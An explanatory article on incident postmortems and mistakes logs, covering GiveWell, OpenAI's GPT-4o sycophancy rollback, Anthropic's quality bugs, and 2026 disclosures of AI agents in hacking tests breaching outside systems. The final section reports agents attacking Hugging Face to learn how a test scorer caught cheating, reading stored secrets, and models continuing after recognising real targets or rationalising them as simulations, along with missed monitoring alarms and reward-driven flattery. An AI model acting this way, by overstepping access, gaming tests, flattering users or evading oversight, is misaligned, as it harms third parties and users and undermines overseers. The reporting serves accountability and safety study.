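# AI labs' public postmortems and the calls for mistakes logs

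## What postmortems and mistakes logs are

A postmortem is an account that an organisation publishes after a failure, explaining what happened, why, and what will change. Software companies have long written them about crashed servers and lost data. More recently, frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), have written them about their models' behaviour. OpenAI published one in 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and Anthropic published one a few months later after bugs made its Claude models' answers worse.

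A mistakes log is a public page where an organisation lists its own errors and adds new ones over time. A handful of charities keep one, and some outsiders want AI labs to start. The main difference from a postmortem, which a team writes once about a single event, is that staff have to return to the log year after year, and their old promises stay visible there beside what they did about them.

### The engineers' postmortem

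*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, covers much of what software engineers mean by the word. It defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent it from happening again. A root cause is the underlying fault, as opposed to the event that triggered it. Teams agree beforehand on which events require a postmortem: downtime past a set threshold, any loss of data, an engineer having to reverse a release, a slow recovery, or monitoring that failed to raise the alarm. Senior engineers review the draft for completeness, and it then usually goes to other engineers inside the company but not to the public.

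Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented outage in which a Shakespeare search service goes down for 66 minutes. The trigger is the discovery of a new sonnet, which raises traffic 88-fold. The root cause is an old bug that permanently ties up a little of the server's resources whenever someone searches for a word that isn't in Shakespeare's previously known works. The new sonnet contains such a word, and everybody is now searching for it. The timeline goes minute by minute. The outage begins at 14:54, the monitoring system pages the engineer on call at 14:55, a colleague finds the bug at 15:18, and service is back at 16:00. A separate line records how the outage was detected, and a reader would look there for an explanation if the alarm had taken days instead of a minute. Directly below that line, a table lists nine fixes, each with a named owner and a mark for done or still to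 do, and three of them are done.

The example postmortem deliberately blames nobody. Google asks people writing a postmortem to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. John Allspaw explained the reasoning in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a Kitchen Soap post about the online marketplace. He argued that engineers who expect punishment keep quiet about the details, so managers know less about how the work gets done and the same accident happens again to somebody else. Allspaw still holds engineers responsible for helping to prevent the next error, because they know the last one best. Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, a talk on a database of nearly 2,000 public incident reports, warned that even searching for a root cause can make people less willing to admit mistakes. That is a good reason not to stop at the last person who touched the system, but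 it doesn't justify giving no explanation at all.

### Status pages

Most failures of an online service get only an entry on a status page, not a postmortem. A status page shows whether a company's services are running and lists recent interruptions. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri et al., 2025) describes the usual sequence of updates: investigating, identified, monitoring, resolved and, occasionally, postmortem. The paper follows a ChatGPT outage of 10 April 2024 through all five. User complaints climbed from about 17:30. OpenAI began investigating at 17:56, found the problem at 20:39, declared the outage over at 20:56 and published an explanation a week later.

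Postmortems were rare in the incident records that Chu and colleagues collected, which run to August 2024. OpenAI had attached one to 29 of 365 incident reports, Anthropic to 2 of 141, and the chatbot company Character.AI to 2 of 36. Many of those incidents were small and perhaps did not need one, but large incidents can also go unexplained. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed within hours of one another on 3 September 2026, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published the times and the affected products but no cause. Complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports, had spiked before the official entries appeared.

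AI companies are not especially bad at reporting root causes. For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), Chu, Ilager and colleagues gathered 3,087 reports from the three big cloud providers but extracted root causes only from Microsoft Azure's 127. Only a quarter of the reports in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which Nash described, identified a root cause, according to the database's 2021 launch announcement on Business Wire.

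Status pages have a further limit that matters more for AI than for most software. Their uptime figures measure whether a service responds, so a chatbot that answers promptly but badly counts as available.

### GiveWell's mistakes page

The mistakes log was popularised by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that looks for cost-effective global health programmes and recommends them to donors. Its own log, last updated in November 2025, lists 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones.

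GiveWell's staff say at the top of their mistakes log that they list errors in research, grantmaking, strategy or operations that could change what people think of GiveWell's work and how far they rely on it. They have tried to include mistakes that may have affected decisions, that they could have prevented, and that led them to change something, especially any that might make a donor reconsider giving. They leave out missteps that mainly reduced GiveWell's own productivity or growth, and they do not list every small research error they correct. They ask readers to report anything missing.

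GiveWell's log used to have a wider scope. The 2015 version also included plans that GiveWell should have made differently, with entries on hiring too early and on failing to notice for seven months in 2008 that its website had stopped counting visitors. Neither entry is on the current page, but the page links to the 2015 version, so readers can compare the two.

Each entry in GiveWell's mistakes log has a date and a title, then a paragraph or more headed "How we fell short", then one on the remedy, usually with the date GiveWell posted it. The more interesting entries also have later updates. In 2018 GiveWell admitted that it had left most of its reviews of aid programmes since 2016 unpublished in internal documents, and said that it planned to make progress in 2020. The next update came in September 2023, when staff acknowledged that they had posted nothing in 2020. In November 2025 they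 reported that their publishing volume had nearly doubled in a year, but that 22 grant pages were still unpublished after three months, eight of them for grants more than six months old. Donors can learn a lot from these updates, including how long GiveWell went without reporting back.

The entry that critics most often raised in the early years concerns December 2007. Under "How we fell short", the staff write that GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, wanted publicity and commented on many blogs using only their first names, without saying that they worked for GiveWell. In a smaller number of cases, they deliberately hid their identities in comments and emails. "Our actions were wrong and rightly damaged GiveWell's reputation," the staff write. They add that work like theirs demands the highest standards of transparency, and that their poor judgment made many people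 who had never come across GiveWell extremely hostile to it. The entry, which links to further details, says that GiveWell fully disclosed what had happened, apologized publicly, notified all existing donors directly and held a board meeting. GiveWell published the audio of the meeting and the penalties imposed, and the board began to oversee staff more closely, particularly what they say in public.

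The details are worse than the summary. According to the full list that GiveWell published, Karnofsky asked where to donate on the community site MetaFilter as "geremiah", answered as "Holden0" with a link to GiveWell, then returned as "geremiah" to praise GiveWell and pick that answer as the best. Karnofsky also sent ten emails to bloggers under a colleague's name, written as if by someone unconnected to GiveWell. The log entry omits how this was discovered. According to Createquity (2008), MetaFilter's administrator noticed the deception and publicised it, and users then found similar posts elsewhere. One of Karnofsky's comments came to light only after the board had met, when a reader of GiveWell's blog pointed it out.

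GiveWell (2008) announced that its board had removed Karnofsky as executive director from 3 January 2008 and offered recent donors their money back. The board also fined each founder $5,000, according to GiveWell's answers to questions about the affair. The response was not blameless in the engineers' sense, and probably could not have been, because the blameless rule suits someone who typed the wrong command in good faith, not leaders who mislead the public. A log that covers conduct as well as accidents will sometimes have to name people.

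Other organisations, mostly charities in GiveWell's circle, copied the page. Sentience Institute, a research group, credits GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators for the idea. Giving What We Can warns that its *Our mistakes* list is not exhaustive and that readers should also look directly at the organisation's work.

### Arguments for and against publishing failures

The first argument for publication is that people learn from it. Google's follow-up chapter on *Postmortem Culture* gives a good example, a script for retiring a rack of servers. Someone ran it a second time, when there were no machines left to retire. The software treated the empty list as meaning no filter, and within minutes it had wiped the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Reinstalling them took two days. A similar fault three years later did far less damage, which Google credits to the fixes listed in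 the first postmortem. This is a company's account of its own success, and an internal document would have served Google just as well. Publication helps people outside the company, but only if they can recognise the cause in their own systems.

The second argument for a mistakes log is trust. GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007) argued for openness because its staff could always be wrong, however hard they worked. When a commenter on the forum Less Wrong later brought up the fake posts, Karnofsky could reply that GiveWell disclosed them on its "shortcomings list", linked from its website's navigation bar. This is better than having to confess again each time. Still, admitting what a crowd has already exposed proves little. Trust should come from entries about mistakes that nobody outside was asking about, such as the two sets of conversation notes that GiveWell published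 before the other party had approved them, which an employee found in a 2012 audit.

Another hope is that admitting errors will become the norm. An organisation that admits errors when most others don't will look careless, but if most of them do it, admissions will stop being news and silence will begin to look odd. However, the first organisations to admit errors suffer the most for it, and if they are treated harshly, the others will learn to say nothing.

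The main objection to publishing mistakes is that opponents in a lawsuit, rivals and journalists can quote a written admission. The usual reply, that an organisation can describe what happened and what it fixed without conceding that it broke any law, seems only partly right. The facts alone may be enough for a plaintiff, and a company facing serious claims has good reason to let its lawyers read the draft. The case for publishing is stronger on reputation, because silence protects a good name only until somebody else finds out, which GiveWell's founders learned in 2007 they could do little to control.

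Another complaint is that organisations confess selectively. Staff choose the entries and can fill a page with harmless ones. Sentience Institute's log includes regret over the title of a TEDx talk, which did badly in search results, while the institute says in the introduction that it has left out a small number of mistakes for privacy. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, passed on a similar caution when the VOID opened, saying that public incident reports are not necessarily unbiased or complete. Publishing criteria and inviting readers to report omissions helps somewhat, because critics can then hold the organisation to a stated standard. Outside scrutiny helps more. The Centre for Effective Altruism, another charity with a mistakes page, added several problems to it around the time that a critic published *Red teaming CEA's community building work*, and the critic then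 had to note that some issues described as missing were now there. The additions were welcome, but they suggest that the page had been incomplete until someone else looked for the omissions.

The last objection is staff time. Google concedes that postmortems take a lot of it, and so reserves them for incidents that meet its triggers. GiveWell limits the work in a similar way by excluding small errors. A threshold reduces the amount of writing, but a log also needs regular updates, which are easy to neglect. The newest entries on Sentience Institute's page are from 2022, and Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our mistakes* is marked as last updated in January 2024. When a page has no recent entries, readers can't tell whether the organization has made no mistakes since then or has stopped recording them.

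### Five questions to ask of any such record

A reader can put the same questions to a status page, a postmortem or a mistakes log.

1. Who decides what goes in? Rules that an organisation fixes before anything breaks are worth more than a choice it makes afterwards. At Google anyone with a stake in an incident can also request a postmortem, a right that a company's customers seldom have.
2. How complete is it? The simplest test is to take a failure already known from elsewhere and look for it.
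3. Does it name a cause? "Elevated errors" is a symptom. An explanation should be specific enough for an outsider to judge whether the fix addresses it.
4. What does it promise? Google's engineers warn against verbs like "improve" and prefer a result that someone can verify, such as an alert that goes off when more than a set share of machines disappears.
5. Does anyone later check the promise? In January 2008 GiveWell's board promised a policy requiring staff to disclose their affiliation whenever they communicated with others, and said that it would publish the policy once it was complete. The log entry on the episode, still on the page 18 years later, has no word on whether it did.

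## How labs explain a model that got worse

Status pages don't show a decline in the quality of a chatbot's answers, so users depend on the lab to tell them what happened. OpenAI explained one bad update in 2025, and Anthropic explained two periods of trouble in 2025 and 2026. In all three cases, the lab's tests didn't catch the faults, and users were complaining before the lab had an explanation.

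### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

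OpenAI explained itself twice. It wrote in the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised better training, more testing by users before release and a choice of default personalities. It did not explain how the update had passed its tests or mention that anybody had doubted the update.

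The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and covers both. It first explains reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. Each of the update's changes, including this signal, had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change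 had contributed.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The release did not depend on any evaluation for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

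OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to rely on its good metrics or its testers' unease. It relied on the metrics, and wrote on 2 May that "this was the wrong call". This is the most useful admission in either post, because it identifies a bad decision as well as a technical fault. It also points to a flaw in the A/B test. A test of whether users like a model can't show that the model is too agreeable, and will probably count that fault as a success.

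Later reporting makes the decision look worse, because it describes a much stronger warning than a few testers feeling that something was off. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others at the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

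The trouble had also started before the update released in late April. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation. The update can't have caused those conversations, so withdrawing it can't have been a complete remedy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though that count was not limited to the April update. A postmortem about one update was too narrow because the problem had built up over months.

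OpenAI's clearest promise was to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and it published results from such evaluations within months. The *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model it released in August 2025, lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The commentary welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a kind that is harder to notice. In the week of the rollback, one expert had told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing the problem would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

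OpenAI took longer to add evaluations for a related problem, emotional reliance, where users come to lean on the chatbot too heavily. In May it admitted that its research on the problem was not yet part of its release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, lists emotional reliance among its newly created evaluation sets.

OpenAI's promise to block a launch based on testers' doubts, even when the metrics look good, matters more but is much harder to check. If OpenAI blocks an update, people outside the company will usually never hear about it.

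### Anthropic's three bugs

Claude got worse in August and September 2025 because of faults in the systems that run it, not because Anthropic had retrained it. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version able to read much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30%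 of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Among requests made through Google's cloud, under 0.0004% were misrouted, and one customer who used Claude that way wrote on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that they had never noticed a problem.

The second bug began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured some TPU servers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each candidate a probability and choosing among the likely ones. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. This put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers and obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

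The third bug also affected how Claude chose tokens. Finding the most likely tokens exactly is slow on a TPU, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed it in late August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, but a deeper bug remained. The symptoms appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

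Anthropic gave several reasons for taking weeks to work this out. Its evaluations did not pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Three bugs with different symptoms on different platforms produced reports that seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the bad answers. The privacy limits are understandable, since few users would want them relaxed. It is harder to excuse that nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change made that day.

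Anthropic kept users informed once it had something to report. In *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, it described two of the bugs on 9 September and promised an update by the end of the week. It posted the update on 12 September and promised a postmortem for the following week, which it also delivered.

Readers mostly liked the detail. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was "really glad" about it. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, appreciated it too, but considered it the minimum level of transparency and thought customers were owed more. The sharpest technical criticism came from Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter whose remarks were reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Hearn noticed that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed its results for a person to read, whereas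 an ordinary software test would pass or fail automatically. Hearn also complained that the planned remedies amounted to relying more on evaluations. Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026). It again describes three overlapping faults, this time in Claude Code and two related products. The underlying models had not changed, and developers who connected to them directly were unaffected.

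The first fault came from a deliberate change to Claude's effort setting, which controls how much it "thinks" in text before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made Claude Code look frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

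The second was a bug in how Claude Code deleted old reasoning. From 26 March, it was supposed to do this once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug also used up their usage allowances faster. Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

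One commenter in Hacker News' *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained how such a bug survives testing. An ordinary test would check that the program deletes old reasoning after an idle hour, which it did, but few people would think to check that it then stopped deleting. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open at the time and thought he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones.

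The third fault was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

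### How long users waited

| Case | First fault | Last fix | Full account | Days from first fault to full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | about 29 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic, Claude models | 5 August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 43 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 50 |

The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because its problem was easier to spot. OpenAI's update changed the model for everyone at once, and a single gushing reply was enough to show the problem, while Anthropic's faults affected some users intermittently. Both companies published their postmortems soon after finishing repairs, and nearly all of Anthropic's delay in 2025 came from finding the bugs.

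That excuse is weaker for 2026, because Anthropic had dealt with two of the three faults by 10 April. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on 16 April, reported that when Axios asked about the complaints, the company pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting. By 16 April, Anthropic had already fixed a bug that made Claude forgetful, and could have told users about it a week before it did.

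### Whether Anthropic repeated its mistake

A user in the April thread on Hacker News asked why the quality checks Anthropic promised in September had not caught the reasoning bug or the prompt change. Anthropic's April postmortem does not mention the September one.

Anthropic's tests detected a small loss from the lower effort setting, and the company decided to accept it, much as OpenAI had given good average results more weight than its testers' unease. The length instruction partly repeated earlier failures of detection, because an evaluation that could have caught the harm existed but Anthropic ran it only after people had complained. The reasoning bug most resembles what happened in 2025, since every internal check passed and users noticed the problem first. More frequent evaluations might not have helped, because an evaluation that starts each task in a new session can't trigger a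 bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

Anthropic's September promises mainly concerned its servers, and it reported no fault in those servers in the spring of 2026. But it had also admitted that its evaluations missed problems users could see, and that weakness remained in the product built on the servers, so users had reason to want their own check. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one that runs a set of programming tasks through Claude Code every day. Its makers cite the September postmortem as their motive.

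In January 2026 an Anthropic employee joined a Hacker News discussion of a daily benchmark like this and confirmed a fault in Claude Code, introduced on 26 January and reversed on the 28th. The fault lasted two days rather than several weeks, but the employee did not explain its cause in the comment. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, warned in the same discussion that running 50 tasks once a day produces a lot of random variation, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which a lab could afford more easily than a volunteer.

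Anthropic made new promises in its April 2026 postmortem: more employees would use the public version of Claude Code, every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and changes that might make Claude less capable would reach users gradually. Outsiders can't see most of this, but they can read the system prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user's example, "short and concise", is not the wording Anthropic withdrew, so both accounts may be accurate.

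### What users objected to

The most common complaint in 2026 was about Anthropic's behavior before the postmortem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported in Fortune that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several users told Fortune or wrote online that they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called a month's wait "crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency and said it had documented the causes in full.

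One exchange shows why users were angry. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and concluded that Claude was now editing code before it had read enough of it. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News on 6 April, posting as bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for her care and fairly pointed out that Claude Code had stopped displaying most of the model's thinking in February, so her files would show less thinking than had taken place. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic abandoned it the next day.

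In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, says that during an incident developers most want to hear that somebody is looking into it, even before anyone knows the cause. This modest step would have spared many people wondering whether their prompts were at fault. Anthropic did roughly this on its status page in September 2025.

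Users also complained about compensation. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that Anthropic had offered no refund or credit in September 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage allowance, which helped those close to their limit. A subscriber who had barely used their weekly allowance gained little, and another who had already downgraded asked whether they would get anything.

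Users also objected that the product changed without proper notice. According to Nolan, Anthropic said it had listed its earlier changes in the public changelog, and it had announced the lower effort setting in a message inside Claude Code. Some users missed the message, and a changelog is little help when it leaves out changes to the system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ felt deceived when Anthropic changed the prompt after publishing test scores obtained with an older one. OpenAI had admitted in 2025 that it did not announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little.

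Many users suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. Anthropic has repeatedly denied this. In September 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in April 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". It told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but attributed the Claude Code faults to specific technical causes.

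Neither postmortem contradicts the denial if "models" means only the underlying models. But the lower effort setting was intentional, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that it made Claude Code slightly less intelligent. Anthropic can fairly reply that it wanted faster answers and that anyone could switch back. In his reply on Hacker News, Cherny also mentioned cost and the number of tokens used. Using fewer tokens saves Anthropic money and makes its customers' allowances last longer. We can't tell from the postmortem which of these reasons mattered most. Someone whose code got worse in March would have had trouble telling a weaker model from a strong model set to think less.

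## How labs disclose safety incidents

In an incident disclosure, a lab publicly admits that its system caused harm or nearly did, often before it can fully explain why. A full postmortem may follow weeks later, or not at all. Users can notice when a chatbot gets worse, but people harmed by a model they don't use may not know until the lab contacts them. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had reached other organisations' systems without permission.

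### Who noticed

In OpenAI's case, the victim noticed the incident first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Willison (2026) points out that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to their own AI agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks by themselves, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the intrusion.

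People at OpenAI saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, but the information did not reach anyone who understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired what it had found and restarted the tests. The leaders handling that incident did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen in May, and the attack peaked less than a week later.

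OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored the models' written reasoning during these tests, as it usually does. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic or at Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had noticed it for about three months.

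Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one for every 47,000 runs, but the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Labs run these tests many thousands of times, so even such low rates can lead to real intrusions, as they did at three organisations.

The Information, a technology news site, broke the news on 5 August that a Meta model had breached an unidentified company and altered its internal systems. Meta published its statement later that day, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. Meta may have been about to disclose the incident anyway, but the timing makes it hard to give the company much credit for volunteering the information.

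The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, disclosed another case on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up dated 31 August. The institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. It had deliberately given the model internet access.

### When the victims were told

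OpenAI told Hugging Face on 21 July that its models were behind the intrusion, one day after making the connection and the same day it disclosed the incident publicly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites the Wall Street Journal's count of about ten days from the intrusion to the notification. OpenAI did not know for most of that time, so the delay is mainly further evidence of poor monitoring. Hugging Face had already shut the intruder out, so it gained only an explanation.

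Notification mattered much more for the organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and contacted the three organisations the next Monday. It reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. In the most serious incident, Claude had accessed a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Without Anthropic's review, that organisation might never have found out.

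On 30 July, three days after it began contacting the victims, Anthropic published its account without naming them. It was still trying to reach the third. This seems the right compromise, because it let other labs start checking their own tests without exposing an organisation that had not yet fixed its systems. But outsiders can't ask the victims whether they agree with Anthropic's version, whereas Hugging Face could publish its own account.

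### First notices and corrections

In its 21 July notice, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. It mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Many readers would have taken the second model to be OpenAI's next product. A week later, OpenAI clarified that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

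OpenAI also disclosed in its 28 July update that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it had seen nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July it added that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research groups.

OpenAI disclosed the damage to its own systems more slowly. On 21 July, it wrote that the models had moved through its "research testing environment". Its staff gave a fuller account on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and the technical report of 26 August included the numbers. According to Axios, agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI also wrote in the July notice that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of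 the 19 July alert, but OpenAI did not mention the warnings in May and June.

The explanation of the agents' motive changed too. In July OpenAI wrote that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test they were taking. The outside investigators later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of making contact with one another. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

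This doesn't make the early notice a mistake, because a company that waits until it is sure leaves everyone else exposed in the meantime. OpenAI also put its dated updates above the original text, so readers can compare them.

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected. By 31 August, Anthropic had corrected its initial judgment and also blamed two alignment problems. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

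Anthropic could have reached the harsher conclusion in July, because its own post already contained the evidence. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was in a real system, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that one of its actions would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic still ended the post by listing differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, nearly all of which favoured Anthropic. It was in the first week of its investigation, too early to make that comparison reliably.

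### The fuller accounts

OpenAI's 37-page technical report came out 36 days after the first notice. Hugging Face, the victim, had published its own postmortem four weeks earlier, on 29 July. Forlini found Hugging Face's version more technical, with code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text. She also noted that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents and did not respond when asked about it. Without the prompt, readers can't judge how far the models strayed from their instructions. Forlini found the agents' messages to one another missing too, though OpenAI had shown them at Black Hat and printed some in a shorter post on the same day as the report.

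OpenAI's account of the causes is fairly specific and goes well beyond a faulty barrier. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded a model for getting round its restrictions, which may have taught it to do so again.

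OpenAI was less consistent about its own responsibility. In the technical report, as quoted by Axios, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It admitted fault only in the shorter post, where it wrote that they "should have".

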